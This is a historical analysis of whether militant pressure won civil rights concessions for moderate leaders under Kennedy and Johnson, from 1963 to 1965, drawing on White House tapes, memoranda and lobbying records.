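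Their memoranda do show some fear of radicals. Between May 29 and July 12 the attorney general held eleven meetings with governors, clergy, lawyers, business owners and others, including one with civil rights leaders on June 22. After the meeting with a council of large companies, Frederick Kappel, the head of the telephone company AT&T, wrote to its members that Robert Kennedy thought exclusion from hotels, restaurants and stores was the main cause of "the emotion and elements of radicalism" that won support for demonstrations and sit-ins. Kennedy wanted to remove the grievance that made people listen to radicals. But the radicalism he described took the form of sit-ins, which CORE, SNCC and SCLC used, so in that meeting, at least, he treated the militants and the nonviolent movement as much the same people.

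Andrews and Gaby make their case for protest partly by ruling out other explanations. They argue that Congress, the civil rights lobby and public opinion changed too little in the first half of 1963 to explain why the administration changed its mind. That seems right, but the Birmingham riot and the Kennedys' warnings about the Black Muslims fall in the same months, and Andrews and Gaby do not try to separate the effects of these from the effect of peaceful protest. They show that mass protest was enough to alarm officials, but not that it would have changed the administration's mind without the fear of something worse. Many of the memoranda they rely on were also written to prepare for meetings with businessmen, so the reasons in them may be the ones that officials expected businessmen to accept.

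### One threat, several audiences

Kennedy used the prospect of Black violence differently with different audiences. On September 19, four days after the church bombing, King and other Black leaders came to the White House to ask for more federal protection. According to the Miller Center's *The Destiny of Our Nation Is Involved* (2024), King said he spoke for some 200 business, professional and other leaders in Birmingham. He told the president that Black people there were near "a breaking point". In the part of the meeting that the historian KC Johnson transcribed in *Civil Rights Tapes*, King said that he and his colleagues preached nonviolence at every moment, but that more and more of their people were asking, "What's the use?"

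King was making the radical flank argument himself, as moderates often do. Without threatening anyone, he presented himself as the person holding back an outcome neither man wanted and asked for help doing it.

Kennedy, by contrast, believed that militant action would hurt the moderates. "If the Negroes should begin to respond and shoot at whites, we lose," he told King. In his view, neither he nor Congress could do much without the support of white people across the country, and armed resistance would end that support. He asked his visitors to keep their nerve, and he did not put soldiers on the streets of Birmingham.

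To white Southerners, Kennedy stressed the other half of the argument. On September 23 he received a group of Birmingham's white leaders. On the tape of the preparatory meeting with his advisers, one participant hopes to "get a little benefit" out of seeing "those bastards". In the Miller Center's *We've Got to Make Progress in This Area* (2024), Kennedy tells the visitors that the country has to make progress or Black people as a whole might lose confidence in the national government. He adds, apparently about the Black leaders he had just seen, "I don't really think they can deliver." He made modest requests, for Black policemen and for Black clerks in the stores. He dismissed the boldest part of his own bill as "nothing", saying that few Black people in Birmingham would have the money to stay in a hotel.

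The two positions are consistent. The threat of militancy helped Kennedy get concessions from white leaders as long as it remained a threat, but actual violence would have lost him the votes he needed. He therefore had a reason to warn white Southerners about extremists whatever he privately believed, which makes his public and semi-public warnings weaker evidence of his views. His question about the Black Muslims on May 12 and Marshall's remark about "uncontrollable" crowds are much more reliable, because neither man was trying to persuade anyone at the time.

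Officials feared militants, but they feared unorganized crowds more. It is harder to argue that this fear raised the value of the moderates, because in May the president considered King a political embarrassment, and in September he thought Birmingham's Black leaders could not deliver. The fear may have raised their value a little, mostly by comparison with people like Jerome Smith.

It is less clear that the fear produced the bill, because the same officials recorded several other reasons for it. In a memorandum of June 4, Louis Oberdorfer, another assistant attorney general, gave Robert Kennedy arguments to use on hotel and theater owners. He wrote that segregation damaged the country's reputation abroad, that disorder was "bad for living and bad for business", that more protest was inevitable, and that the demonstrators were right. He stated the last point as firmly as anything else in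 the document. Real Time 1960s' *RFK Pushes Administration's Civil Rights Bill* reports that when Robert Kennedy defended the bill before a Senate committee on July 1, he promised to root out "the evils which have caused recent demonstrations" and called discrimination, above all, morally wrong. Some in the administration also thought that President Kennedy could not win in 1964 without a major civil rights initiative, although Robert Kennedy told Baldwin's guests that the election was a reason for caution.

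The May 11 riot is the strongest candidate for a single event that hurried the decision, because it happened between the news conference where Kennedy said he lacked jurisdiction and the meeting where his advisers agreed on a new law. But the merchants' agreement and the worldwide reaction to the police dogs also came in those twelve days, while demonstrations were spreading from city to city.

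## The established organizations as negotiating partners, 1963 and 1964

Kennedy could not pass the civil rights bill he sent to Congress in June 1963 without help from outside the government. Many of the Republicans whose votes he needed came from states with few Black voters. The established organizations could help him in ways that an angry crowd could not. He knew who their leaders were, and their demands were specific enough for a lawyer to turn into sections of a bill. Some of the organizations had employed lobbyists in Washington for years. They could also shape protest to some extent, though they were much less able to stop it.

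### The White House meeting of June 22

A. Philip Randolph's plan for a march on Washington predated the bill. According to DocsTeach's *Official Program March on Washington*, from the National Archives' teaching site, he first proposed it in late 1962 and got little response from other leaders. By the following spring he was preparing an October march for jobs. After Birmingham, King wanted a mass protest in support of a civil rights bill, and the two plans merged. *JFK, A. Philip Randolph and the March on Washington*, a lesson from the White House Historical Association, reports that Randolph announced the march at a White House gathering on June 21. Kennedy asked the leaders to return the next day to discuss it.

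Kennedy told the civil rights leaders on June 22 that his approval rating had fallen from 60 to 47 percent since he took his stand on civil rights, and that he might lose the next election because of it. When Whitney Young of the Urban League asked whether he opposed the March on Washington, Kennedy said it had been a big mistake to announce it before the bill had even reached a committee. "We want success in the Congress, not a big show on the Capitol," he said.

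Randolph replied that "the Negroes are already in the streets" and doubted that they would leave even if the leaders called them off. He asked whether it was not better for disciplined civil rights organizations to lead them than to leave them to people who cared nothing for civil rights or nonviolence. Today in Civil Liberties History's *President Kennedy Tries, Fails to Get Civil Rights Leaders to Cancel March* gives a different wording of the reply, and Germany lists no tape for that day, so Randolph's exact words are uncertain. In both versions he admits that the leaders had limited control.

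This was the radical flank argument again, now used by a moderate to bargain with Kennedy. Randolph argued that the established leaders could guide the protests but conceded that they could not end them. To accept both points, Kennedy had to believe that leading a protest was easier than stopping one.

The leaders disagreed about tactics. King said that marching and ordinary politics could complement each other. *Leading from the Back* (Ryan, 2009), a study of Wilkins that relies heavily on the NAACP's papers, explains that Wilkins and Young feared demonstrations would endanger the bill. Wilkins preferred to identify the members of Congress whose votes mattered most and lobby them. Vice President Johnson also thought that votes would come from private deals. Kennedy did not get the march canceled at the meeting. He also took King aside and tried to persuade him to fire a top aide who was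 allegedly a Communist.

More important for the bill, the meeting also gave the Leadership Conference on Civil Rights the job of coordinating outside support for it. The Leadership Conference was a coalition of civil rights, labor, religious and other groups dating from the early 1950s. Gelbman (2025), in *Washington Representative Careers and the Institutionalization of the Civil Rights Movement*, notes that it soon opened a Washington office to do this.

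### From opposition to cooperation

By the middle of July, representatives of the attorney general were meeting Randolph and his deputy, Bayard Rustin, to work through the plans for August 28. The marchers would walk less than a mile to a rally at the Lincoln Memorial. The government also prepared for trouble. Washington canceled all leave for its 2,900 police officers and banned liquor sales for the day, while several thousand soldiers stood by in Maryland and Virginia. One of the president's organizers stood behind Lincoln's statue, where he could cut the power to the loudspeakers if a speaker stirred up the crowd too much.

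Kennedy declined to speak at the rally and would not meet the leaders just before it, in case the day went badly or they denounced him from the platform for refusing their demands.

Kennedy opposed the march in June and lent it federal help in July, which counts as a small concession. Randolph's warning that other leaders were waiting to take over may have moved him. But Kennedy had no easy way to stop a lawful march, and a disorderly one would have damaged his civil rights bill, so he had reason to help even if he did not believe the warning.

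The organizations placed limits on the march too. At a planning meeting in New York in early July, Wilkins went around the room tapping people on the shoulder and telling them to leave. James Forman of SNCC, the Birmingham minister Fred Shuttlesworth and Rustin all left. Wilkins also objected to Rustin as director because of his pacifism, his past association with Communism and an arrest for a homosexual act, which he thought would give the march's critics an easy target. The group compromised by giving Randolph the title and letting Rustin do the work. The leaders then drew up an agreement that ruled out sit-ins "in Congress, the streets, in places of public accommodation" and asked anyone who wanted one to stay away. Since the agreement mentions Congress, someone had probably proposed a sit-in there.

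Last, the leaders got John Lewis, the chairman of SNCC, to soften his speech for the rally. In his draft, Lewis called Kennedy's bill "too little too late" and said SNCC could not in good conscience support it. He also promised to march through the South as the Union general William Sherman had in the Civil War, but nonviolently. The White House obtained a copy and disliked the passage on the bill. The Catholic archbishop of Washington, Patrick O'Boyle, refused to give the opening prayer unless the Sherman passage changed. On the eve of the march, Lewis agreed to alter one small line. The next day, after Randolph appealed to him at the memorial, he agreed to more changes.

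In the speech he delivered, Lewis supported the bill "with great reservations" and left out the reference to Sherman. But he kept his main complaint, that the bill would not protect demonstrators from police dogs and fire hoses. That summer Wilkins called the bill the most comprehensive any president had sent to Congress, but he made a closely related criticism, that it let the Justice Department sue only over schools. The two men differed more in tone, and in whether to endorse the bill, than in what they thought it lacked.

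### What the leaders asked for on August 28

About 250,000 people came to the march, which was peaceful. Afterward nine of the leaders met Kennedy at the White House, where he taped the conversation. The Miller Center's *We're on Our Way* (2023) has excerpts. Wilkins told the president the march had shown that he, King, Young and the others had not "dreamed up this civil rights business". He said people had given up two or three days' pay to come, and some had paid $300 for a round-trip flight from Los Angeles. This was a useful point for a negotiator to make, because it meant Kennedy could not settle the matter by satisfying a few leaders.

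Randolph called jobs and public accommodations "the powder kegs" in Black communities. He thanked Kennedy for his sympathy but said the country would be much further along if the administration had shown the same attitude two years earlier. He then asked for a way to train plumbers, electricians and bricklayers much faster than apprenticeships did. Walter Reuther, the head of the autoworkers' union, warned about militants. He said that if men of goodwill failed to carry out the new law in their own communities, "the apostles of hatred" would fill the vacuum and riots would follow.

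Wilkins had the job of turning the discussion from what he described as an afternoon of superlative oratory to legislation. The group asked for a fair employment commission and for the Justice Department to have the power to intervene in discrimination cases. Kennedy refused because he feared losing Republican votes. Instead, he asked them to keep in touch about the vote count, and he asked Randolph to tell reporters on the way out that both parties would support "the right thing".

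At least one of the march's leaders went on to seek Republican support for the civil rights bill. Eugene Carson Blake, a Presbyterian leader and one of the march's chairmen, visited former President Eisenhower at Kennedy's request and reported back by the end of September. The leaders had gained access to the president and a role in the effort to pass his bill, but the march had not changed the bill's contents.

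### Malcolm X's charge of a takeover

Ten weeks later, at a Baptist church in Detroit, Malcolm X gave a hostile account of the march's origins in *Message to the Grass Roots* (1963). He said ordinary Black people had planned to march on the Senate and the White House, bring the government to a halt and lie down on airport runways. By his account, this frightened Washington, and Kennedy summoned the national leaders and told them to call off the march. When they admitted that they could not stop it because they had not started it, Kennedy offered to put them at the head of it.

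In the rest of the speech, Malcolm X said that white donors had then bought the leaders' cooperation through a new fund-raising body, the Council for United Civil Rights Leadership. He said the march lost its anger after the leaders invited white labor and religious figures to join them, and he compared it to strong coffee with too much cream. By his account, the organizers told marchers when to arrive, which signs to carry and what to sing, and told them to be "out of town by sundown".

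This is a charge of co-optation, which means drawing leaders into cooperation in a way that softens their demands or tactics. Comparing the two manuals the organizers printed for local groups is a good way to test the charge. They issued the March on Washington for Jobs and Freedom's *Organizing Manual No. 1* (1963) after the official call of July 12 and *Organizing Manual No. 2* (1963) shortly before the march.

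| Subject | First manual | Final manual |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Six Black leaders | Ten chairmen, including four white labor and religious leaders |
| White House | A "massive demonstration" there | No marchers, only a meeting between the leaders and the president |
| Capitol Hill | Delegates to visit legislators who had not agreed to meet their constituents | No visits; legislators invited to the Lincoln Memorial |
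| Filibuster | Groups of 1,000 or 2,000 people to come to Washington while it lasted | No plan |
| Slogans | Official ones only | Official ones only |
| Police | An end to police brutality against peaceful demonstrators | No separate demand |
| Justice Department | No demand for new powers | Power to sue over any violation of constitutional rights |
| Federal money | No demand to withhold it | None for programs that discriminate |
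| Jobs | Public works, a fair employment law and a $2 minimum wage | Training and placement, a fair employment law and a higher minimum wage |

Malcolm X was right about many of the details. The organizers did dictate the slogans, the hour of arrival and the song, and they wanted everyone to leave the same day. They dropped the demonstration at the White House and the visits to Capitol Hill while they were meeting regularly with the Justice Department. They described keeping 100,000 people away from Congress as a "new concept of lobbying", which sounds like an attempt to make a retreat look bold. But neither manual shows who asked for the change. Wilkins had his own reasons to want it, since he disliked mass demonstrations and had told a Senate committee that he could not guarantee a peaceful march.

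Malcolm X's account of the march's origin is weaker. Randolph had proposed the march before Birmingham, and he announced it to Kennedy himself. The words Malcolm X gave to the national leaders, "I'm not even in it", do not fit Randolph or King. They would have fit Wilkins, who at first thought a march made sense only if there was a filibuster. The line about leaders who could not stop the protests is close to what Randolph said on June 22. Malcolm X heard it as a servant's excuse, but Randolph had used it to argue that the march should go ahead.

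The charge fails most clearly on the demands, which became more numerous and specific as the tactics became milder. The final list included the general power to sue that Robert Kennedy had opposed in May and the fair employment law that his brother would refuse on the afternoon of the march. The organizers added in small print that not every supporting group endorsed every item. Today in Civil Liberties History goes further than Malcolm X in claiming that the administration and its allies controlled "all the important decisions". If they had, they would surely have kept those two demands off the list. The government made the march safer by cooperating with its leaders, but did not get them to reduce their demands.

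### The lobbyists behind the Civil Rights Act

The Leadership Conference's lobbyists went constantly to Capitol Hill, which the marchers stayed away from. Historians of the movement have mostly ignored these lobbyists. In the usual account, protesters forced civil rights onto the agenda, politicians then settled the issue among themselves, and Black organizations began lobbying only after 1965, when more Black Southerners could vote.

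Gelbman tested that account with the coalition's sign-in sheets. The Washington representatives of its member groups met 44 times in the year before the act passed. They seldom kept minutes, but the sign-in sheets survive in the Library of Congress. Gelbman listed the 133 people who signed in at least twice and added five whom other records showed to be important. The sheets give only names and organizations, so Gelbman pieced together the 138 careers from obituaries, memoirs, hiring notices and genealogical records.

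More than half of the 138 people on the list were salaried representatives of national organizations. They attended most regularly, including in July 1963, when the coalition chose which amendments to seek. Perhaps a quarter had become involved through protest, most of them students or recent graduates who attended a few meetings late in the campaign. About a fifth were clergy and local activists from Washington. Some twenty people had lobbied Congress continuously for at least ten years, and about 25 had moved between government and lobbying, many of them through Franklin Roosevelt's agencies.

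Clarence Mitchell, who chaired the meetings, was one of these. He had worked for Roosevelt's wartime Fair Employment Practices Committee before joining the NAACP's Washington office in 1946, and had run the office since 1950. The Clarence Mitchell Papers' *Lion in the Lobby* records his nickname, the "101st senator". He regularly attended strategy meetings with leading officials and legislators, along with Joseph Rauh, a liberal lawyer, and Andrew Biemiller, a former congressman who was the main labor federation's chief lobbyist. The churches also had lobbyists, who by many accounts did the most to win over legislators from the Midwest and the Mountain West, where Black voters were scarce and Kennedy needed Republican support.

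The groups that organized protests also lobbied. The NAACP, SCLC, SNCC and CORE started most of the civil rights protests that the New York Times reported between 1961 and 1965, and all four sent people to the coalition's meetings. SNCC opened a Washington office in October 1963, and SCLC opened one the following February. CORE never opened one, but it sent a representative to about half the meetings. Jerome Smith, the Freedom Rider who had told Robert Kennedy in May 1963 that he was losing hope in nonviolence, represented it twice.

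SNCC wanted a technical change to the law on appeals. Southern officials tied up its money by bringing cases against its voter registration workers. SNCC's lawyers would move these cases to federal court, but unsympathetic district judges sent them back to the state courts, and the law allowed no appeal. In the summer of 1963 a young lawyer named Frank Tuerkheimer worked in Washington to get the rule changed. Title IX of the Civil Rights Act changed it, although it is unclear how much SNCC's lobbying contributed.

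One organization could therefore be an outsider in Mississippi and an insider in Washington in the same week. The radical flank claim requires that officials could distinguish a group that frightened them from a group they could deal with, but in 1963 the same groups often filled both roles. Gelbman's evidence therefore favors explaining that year's concessions as ordinary bargaining with the protesters themselves. The evidence is more consistent with the radical flank claim if the group that frightened officials was the Nation of Islam, which had no part in the coalition, or street crowds, which had no lobbyists.

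The study also suggests that decades of patient lobbying were not enough on their own. Several of the same lobbyists had tried in 1958 to win the Justice Department a general power to sue, and in 1962 to restrict literacy tests for voters. Both attempts failed. The lobbyists were skilled and experienced then too, but they lacked a president committed to a major bill, and Gelbman accepts that protest was essential in producing that commitment. From June 1963, the lobbyists kept up the pressure for a full year by bringing friendly members to the floor when opponents tried to stall and by filling the galleries during the filibuster.

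It is harder to say how many votes they changed. The signatures show only that people attended meetings, and Gelbman does not claim to measure influence. In the autumn of 1963, Kennedy doubted that the coalition could deliver enough votes for the stronger House bill it wanted, and he went ahead with the weaker one. Wilkins wired members of Congress that a vote for the softened version was a vote for "so little as to be of dubious value". He kept lobbying for the bill anyway, since the NAACP had no better option.

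### Rivals for members and money

The leaders Kennedy dealt with as a group were competing with one another. In mid-June 1963, King announced a bail fund named for Medgar Evers, the NAACP's field secretary in Mississippi, who had been murdered days earlier. Wilkins was furious because the money would go to King's organization. According to Ryan, Wilkins complained to his nephew that Evers had been "an NAACP man all the way" and that King was now after the donations.

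Wilkins then told an audience in Alexandria, Virginia, that the other groups "furnish the noise and get the publicity" while the NAACP supplied the people and paid the bills. He said that giving those groups money was like a Baptist giving to the Presbyterian Church. Less than a week later, he and King were at the White House as partners. Malcolm X used the quarrel in his Detroit speech, and the newspapers support him on this point.

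The rivalry also affected tactics. In Jackson, Mississippi, local NAACP members had been boycotting downtown stores since late 1962 with little attention from the national office. After King succeeded in Birmingham, Gloster Current, who supervised the NAACP's branches, warned his staff on May 13 that "King forces" would probably choose Jackson next, and he wanted more direct action. King told his aides "We've baptized brother Wilkins" after Wilkins flew to Jackson, joined a picket line outside a variety store and let the police arrest him.

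Almost at once, Wilkins and Current halted the demonstrations and put more conservative people on the local strategy committee. The cost of bail, quarrels between the national office and local leaders, and worry about offending the Kennedys may all have contributed. The NAACP, the most moderate of the protest organizations, had become more militant for a few weeks because it feared losing ground to King. That same month, the Kennedys were describing King as the moderate alternative to the Black Muslims. Pressure from a more radical competitor can change how moderates act as well as how officials treat them.

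Wilkins could stop a march that his own office was paying for, but he had much less power over his members' mood. At the NAACP's convention in Chicago that July, delegates booed the mayor, Richard Daley, and more than 200 of them walked out of a workshop led by a critic of the association's tactics. The convention endorsed picketing, sit-ins and boycotts, and called for "immediate corrective action" against any NAACP unit that obstructed them.

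The national leaders also could not end protests in the towns where they began. This limited what they could offer in return for concessions, including in July 1964, when several of them called for a pause in demonstrations. In St. Augustine, Florida, young members of the local NAACP picketed segregated lunch counters through the summer of 1963. A court sentenced four of them, aged 14 to 16, to schools for delinquents, and they spent months in the local jail. The NAACP's national office paid little attention. The branch's leader, Robert Hayling, left the organization at the end of the year and turned to SCLC, which brought mass demonstrations to St. Augustine in spring 1964, while the Leadership Conference's lobbyists were trying to get the civil rights bill through the Senate.

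## Johnson's dealings with moderates and militants, 1963 to 1968

Johnson secretly recorded almost 700 hours of telephone calls as president. The recordings are much better evidence for his first two years than for his last three, because he taped far fewer conversations after 1965, as Germany notes in *LBJ and the America Yet to Come*. If Johnson never mentions militants in the 1964 calls, that counts against the claim that militant pressure won concessions for moderates, but the same absence in the 1967 calls would be very weak evidence.

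Johnson's presidency also allows a rough test of whether militancy won concessions for moderates. Johnson remained president from late 1963 to 1968, and Wilkins, Young and King still led their organizations, while SNCC and CORE turned to Black Power and the riots grew far larger. If militancy helped the moderates, the biggest gains should have come after the summer of 1965. The test is rough because the war in Vietnam, the membership of Congress and the movement's demands also changed.

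### Early calls to Wilkins, Young and King

Johnson inherited a civil rights bill that had not yet reached the House floor. Filvaroff and Wolfinger, who both worked on the bill in Washington, write in *The Origin and Enactment of the Civil Rights Act of 1964* (1995) that the decisive argument for it in the Kennedy White House had been fear of spreading demonstrations and a lost election. Five days after the assassination, Johnson gave Congress a different reason, asking it to pass the bill in Kennedy's memory.

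He also began courting the civil rights leaders. In his first three months he called or met Wilkins seven times, Ryan reports, and a White House schedule for about the same period lists four contacts with Young, three with James Farmer of CORE and two with King. The historians Robert David Johnson, Kent Germany and colleagues write in *Lyndon Johnson and Roy Wilkins on 6 February 1964* that Wilkins talked to the president by telephone more than any other Black leader did. Farmer, whose group had launched the Freedom Rides, had slightly more contact with the president than King did, so moderation alone did not determine how much contact each leader had.

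Wilkins got some small concessions from these calls. On January 6, 1964, Johnson asked his opinion of two possible judges, one of them Leon Higginbotham. Wilkins said he would take Higginbotham's appointment as a personal favor, and Johnson appointed him that day. In the same call, Johnson told Wilkins to lobby Everett Dirksen of Illinois, the Senate Republican leader, by pointing out that Black voters would reward candidates who backed the civil rights bill. Johnson needed Dirksen to break the filibuster, which required a two-thirds vote. No attempt to end debate on a civil rights bill had won even a simple majority since 1950.

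In Ryan's account of these calls, the two men discussed votes and appointments but not militants. In public, Wilkins did warn that if the bill failed, many Black people would give up on legislation and turn to direct action. Ryan thinks Johnson also expected violence if the bill failed. That is plausible, but Johnson hardly needed the warning to support the bill, because he had already staked his reputation on it. Farmer, who had reason to resent Johnson by 1971, still said that Johnson had fought hard for the bill. Johnson had told him that it would pass easily without the section on public accommodations, but had refused to give that section up.

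### The pause in demonstrations, July 1964

Two weeks after Johnson signed the act, a white police officer in New York shot and killed James Powell, a Black fifteen-year-old. Residents fought the police in Harlem, and riots followed in other northern cities, including Rochester and Philadelphia. Republicans had just nominated Barry Goldwater, an Arizona senator who had voted against the Civil Rights Act. Germany writes in *Lyndon B. Johnson and Civil Rights* that the disorders worried the administration deeply because they could help Goldwater win over white voters. In private, Johnson suspected that the riots were a plot by Communists, or by rich Texas conservatives who wanted to destroy him. He apparently did not suspect Black militant groups of organizing them.

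Wilkins also feared Goldwater. On July 22 he sent telegrams calling the main civil rights leaders to a meeting, and warned that the wrong moves could elect Goldwater and bring on ten years of increasingly violent disorder. He and Johnson spoke on July 28. The log of that call, the LBJ Presidential Library's *Telephone conversation # 4361*, lists voter registration, the coming meeting "to call off demonstrations", a Senate race in Delaware and the Georgia Klan's support for Goldwater. It is unclear whether Johnson, Wilkins or Young first thought of a moratorium. Ryan finds that Johnson never explicitly asked for one but made it plain that he wanted one.

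Wilkins, Young, King and Randolph signed a statement recommending a "broad curtailment" of demonstrations until the election. In a second statement, the leaders condemned the riots but asked for civilian review of the police. Farmer and John Lewis of SNCC refused to sign the call for a pause. Wilkins then told people that both men privately agreed with it, which they denied.

Farmer gave his reasons for not signing in the LBJ Presidential Library's oral history *James Farmer -- Interview II* (1971). He did not believe that demonstrations would elect Goldwater, because white opponents of civil rights had always been there and had only become more vocal. He also thought the leaders would look ridiculous if they called off protests that then went on anyway, since "we did not have the power to stop them." Randolph, who did sign, had told Kennedy much the same thing a year earlier.

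After his refusal, Farmer could no longer reach Johnson by telephone and got form letters from "an assistant to the assistant" instead. At the signing of the Voting Rights Act a year later, Johnson looked straight at him and passed him over several times while handing out souvenir pens. Farmer thought Johnson had invited him only because the other leaders would have protested if he hadn't. The refusal may not fully explain Johnson's coldness, because Farmer believed that his support for the Mississippi Freedom Democratic Party in August 1964 also contributed to it.

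This is the best evidence from Johnson's presidency that fear of disorder made a president value moderates more. But the moderates, not Johnson, made the concession. They gave up a tactic for three months and kept their access to the White House, while he gave them nothing new. Wilkins's closeness to Johnson hurt him somewhat within his own organization. Jack Tanner, a dissident on the NAACP's board, complained that Wilkins had "elected the President of the United States" with his moratorium, and wanted him to resign. The association's membership fell from more than 534,500 at the end of 1963 to just under 456,000 a year later, although nothing ties that loss to the moratorium in particular.

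### Two seats at Atlantic City

The Mississippi Freedom Democratic Party sent 68 delegates to the Democratic convention in late August 1964. SNCC and other groups had organized the mostly Black party because the state's regular Democrats kept Black people out, and its delegates wanted the regulars' seats. Johnson discussed the dispute in more than 70 recorded calls, partly because the Freedom Democrats could force a televised vote of the whole convention. To do so, they needed the support of only 11 of the 110 Credentials Committee members and then eight state delegations. In mid-August, about 37 committee members were sympathetic.

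Johnson's aides pressed these members one by one until fewer than 11 were left. The FBI supplied some of the administration's information. It sent almost thirty agents to Atlantic City, where they tapped King's hotel room and the Freedom Democrats' headquarters, and some posed as reporters. A congressional investigation later concluded that most of what they passed to the White House was "purely political".

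On August 25 the committee approved a settlement that gave two at-large seats to Aaron Henry and Ed King, admitted the rest of the Freedom Democrats as guests, and required the regular delegates to promise loyalty to the party. The settlement also created a commission to make sure that state delegations in 1968 were racially inclusive. The Freedom Democrats voted twice to reject the offer. All but three of the regular delegates walked out.

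Farmer objected that the party's leaders had named the two delegates themselves. He said the Freedom Democrats might well have picked the same men, but Black people had seen too much of "the establishment picking our leaders". Henry was both president of the NAACP in Mississippi and one of the Freedom Democrats' own leaders, so his selection doesn't clearly show a preference for a moderate. Nor had Wilkins, the national head of the NAACP, asked Johnson to keep the other Freedom Democrats out. Wilkins had told Johnson on August 15 that the recent discovery of three murdered civil rights workers in Mississippi would put him in an "untenable position" if he opposed seating them.

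The tapes show a fear of militants, but in this dispute it worked against concession. On September 5 Walter Reuther, who had helped Johnson press the settlement, congratulated him on avoiding disaster. If the Freedom Democrats had won, Reuther said, the party would have lost the South, and Northerners would have said, "What the hell? The Freedom Riders have captured the Democratic Party." Johnson said a victory for them would have run out "all those white folks". The log of a call with Wilkins about the dispute, SNAC's *LBJ Recording of Telephone Conversation*, also lists political trouble in the South and the large states. Reuther and Johnson worried about how white voters would see a party that gave militants what they asked for, and this negative flank effect limited the offer to two seats.

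The new rule on delegations had more effect than the seats. In 1968 the Democrats excluded Mississippi's white delegation and seated civil rights workers in its place, but by then many of the young activists who had gone to Atlantic City had given up on the party.

### The voting rights bill before Selma

The recordings show that Johnson was planning voting rights legislation before the marches in Selma, Alabama, in early 1965, where accounts of the Voting Rights Act usually begin. Reports of voter intimidation and the loss of five Deep South states in the November election had stung him. On December 14, 1964, he told Nicholas Katzenbach, the acting attorney general, to undertake the "greatest midnight legislative drafting" since the New Deal. Four days later he discussed voting legislation with King at the White House.

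On January 15, 1965, Johnson returned a call from King, who wanted him to appoint a Black member of the cabinet. *Lyndon B. Johnson and Martin Luther King Jr. on 15 January 1965*, a transcript by Germany, Matthews and Selverstone, shows that Johnson spent much of the call on legislation. He wanted to pass bills on education, medical care and poverty first, because a southern filibuster against a voting bill could hold up everything else, and he asked King to keep the plan quiet. In the meantime, King could help by finding the worst example of discrimination against Black voters and publicizing it on radio, on television and from pulpits. King pointed out that fewer than 40 percent of eligible Black people were registered to vote in the five southern states that Johnson had lost.

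Neither King nor Johnson mentioned militants or riots in the published conversation, though the Harlem riot had happened only six months earlier. They talked as allies with a shared interest in Black votes. King did not warn Johnson about what might happen if the bill was delayed, as he had warned Kennedy in September 1963, perhaps because Johnson was already offering him a law.

Ryan judges Johnson's intentions that winter less generously than Germany does, because Johnson gave voting rights only two lines in his State of the Union address and left them out of his inaugural speech. Wilkins also thought that Johnson wanted to see how the 1964 act worked before starting another fight in Congress. Johnson's private orders to Katzenbach show that he meant to propose a voting rights law, but not when he would have done so if nothing had happened in Selma.

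### Selma

Black people were a majority in the county around Selma, but only 335 of its 9,877 registered voters were Black. King's SCLC began demonstrating there in January, and the police arrested him at the start of February. On February 4, while King was in jail, Malcolm X spoke at Brown Chapel, the church where the marchers gathered, at the invitation of SNCC workers. Coretta Scott King, who also spoke there, later recalled Malcolm X telling her that he had not come to make her husband's work harder, and that white people might be more willing to listen to King if they realized what the alternative was. Gunmen killed Malcolm X in New York on February 21.

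Malcolm X was describing an attempt to produce the radical flank effect. If Coretta King remembered his remark accurately, it is good evidence of what he intended, but it cannot show that the plan worked. That same day, Johnson told reporters that all Americans should be indignant when anyone is denied the vote, and a federal judge ordered Selma's registrar to make it easier for Black people to register. Neither is clear evidence of Malcolm X's influence, because the Justice Department had won the order in court and Johnson had told Katzenbach to draft the bill seven weeks earlier. Germany's account of Johnson's calls that winter does not mention Malcolm X.

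On March 7, 1965, state troopers and a sheriff's posse attacked about 600 peaceful marchers at the Edmund Pettus Bridge, and two days later white men fatally beat James Reeb, a minister from Boston. Johnson announced the voting rights bill to Congress on March 15. Even before the attack, he had been under pressure to send it. On February 6 his press secretary had promised a strong message, and Republicans were preparing a bill of their own. Still, the attack ended Johnson's plan to keep voting rights from delaying his other bills.

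On March 8 Johnson complained privately to his aide Bill Moyers about a sit-in at the Justice Department, and about television coverage that made King look as if he "was in charge of the country and taking it over". He did not compare King with anyone more dangerous. According to the Los Angeles Times' *LBJ Voiced Civil Rights Strategy on Tape*, Alabama's governor, George Wallace, said three days before the final march that it might look like "a revolution", and added, "We have some revolutionaries down here." Johnson told him that such talk upset everyone. In the published excerpt, Johnson did not make the argument Kennedy had made to the Alabama editors, that they should deal with King or face someone worse.

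The bill therefore seems to have come when it did because of King's own disruption and the white violence it provoked. Lobbying mattered less than it had in 1964. Katzenbach later said that the Leadership Conference had not been much needed, although at the time a White House aide thanked Wilkins for its work. The administration also refused two of Wilkins's requests: a ban on poll taxes in state elections, which officials thought might be unconstitutional, and a rule that would have sent federal examiners to more counties. On July 7, King was still pressing Johnson to protect the bill. American RadioWorks describes Johnson's first response as defensive, and Johnson complained that he was fighting Congress alone. The final votes were 328 to 70 in the House and 79 to 18 in the Senate.

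### Watts and the leaders who stayed close

Five days after Johnson signed the Voting Rights Act, a traffic stop in the Watts section of Los Angeles set off a riot that killed 34 people. Johnson was at his ranch in Texas and for days would not answer calls from Joseph Califano, his chief domestic aide, who had to approve military supplies for the city without him. When he began taking calls, Johnson sounded more sympathetic than angry. He told John McCone, the former head of the CIA, that people in the ghettos had "absolutely nothing to live for", and he talked to King about children living with rats. King feared "a full-scale race war". Johnson answered that time was running out and he needed King's help getting antipoverty money through Congress.

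This is better evidence for the crisis route than anything in the calls of 1964. Johnson privately treated a riot as a reason to do more and asked a moderate leader for help. But he told King that he was "having hell up here with this Congress", and he soon became more cautious. He had promised a large White House conference on Black economic progress for that November. After Watts he replaced it with a small planning session and postponed the full conference until June 1966. Officials then kept controversial subjects off the agenda, and SNCC boycotted the conference.

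Johnson was grateful to Wilkins but expected more help in return. On October 30, 1965, he reminded Wilkins of the summer of 1964, when there had been "a lot of marching" and "you and one or two others stopped it and we won an election". He said they now needed another decision like that. Wilkins replied that he was preaching voter registration everywhere he went. Neither man seems to have considered that the Los Angeles rioters could already vote, or that Wilkins had no more power over them than Johnson did.

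Three weeks later the New York Times quoted Wilkins as suggesting that Democrats might lose votes if Johnson did not make Robert Weaver, a Black housing official, head of the new housing department. Wilkins telephoned Johnson to say the newspaper had misquoted him. He told reporters that the president knew it was "an empty threat", and he feared it had cost Black people a seat in the cabinet. Johnson appointed Weaver in January. The appointment was an important concession, but Johnson had told King a year earlier, before Selma and Watts, that Weaver would probably get the job.

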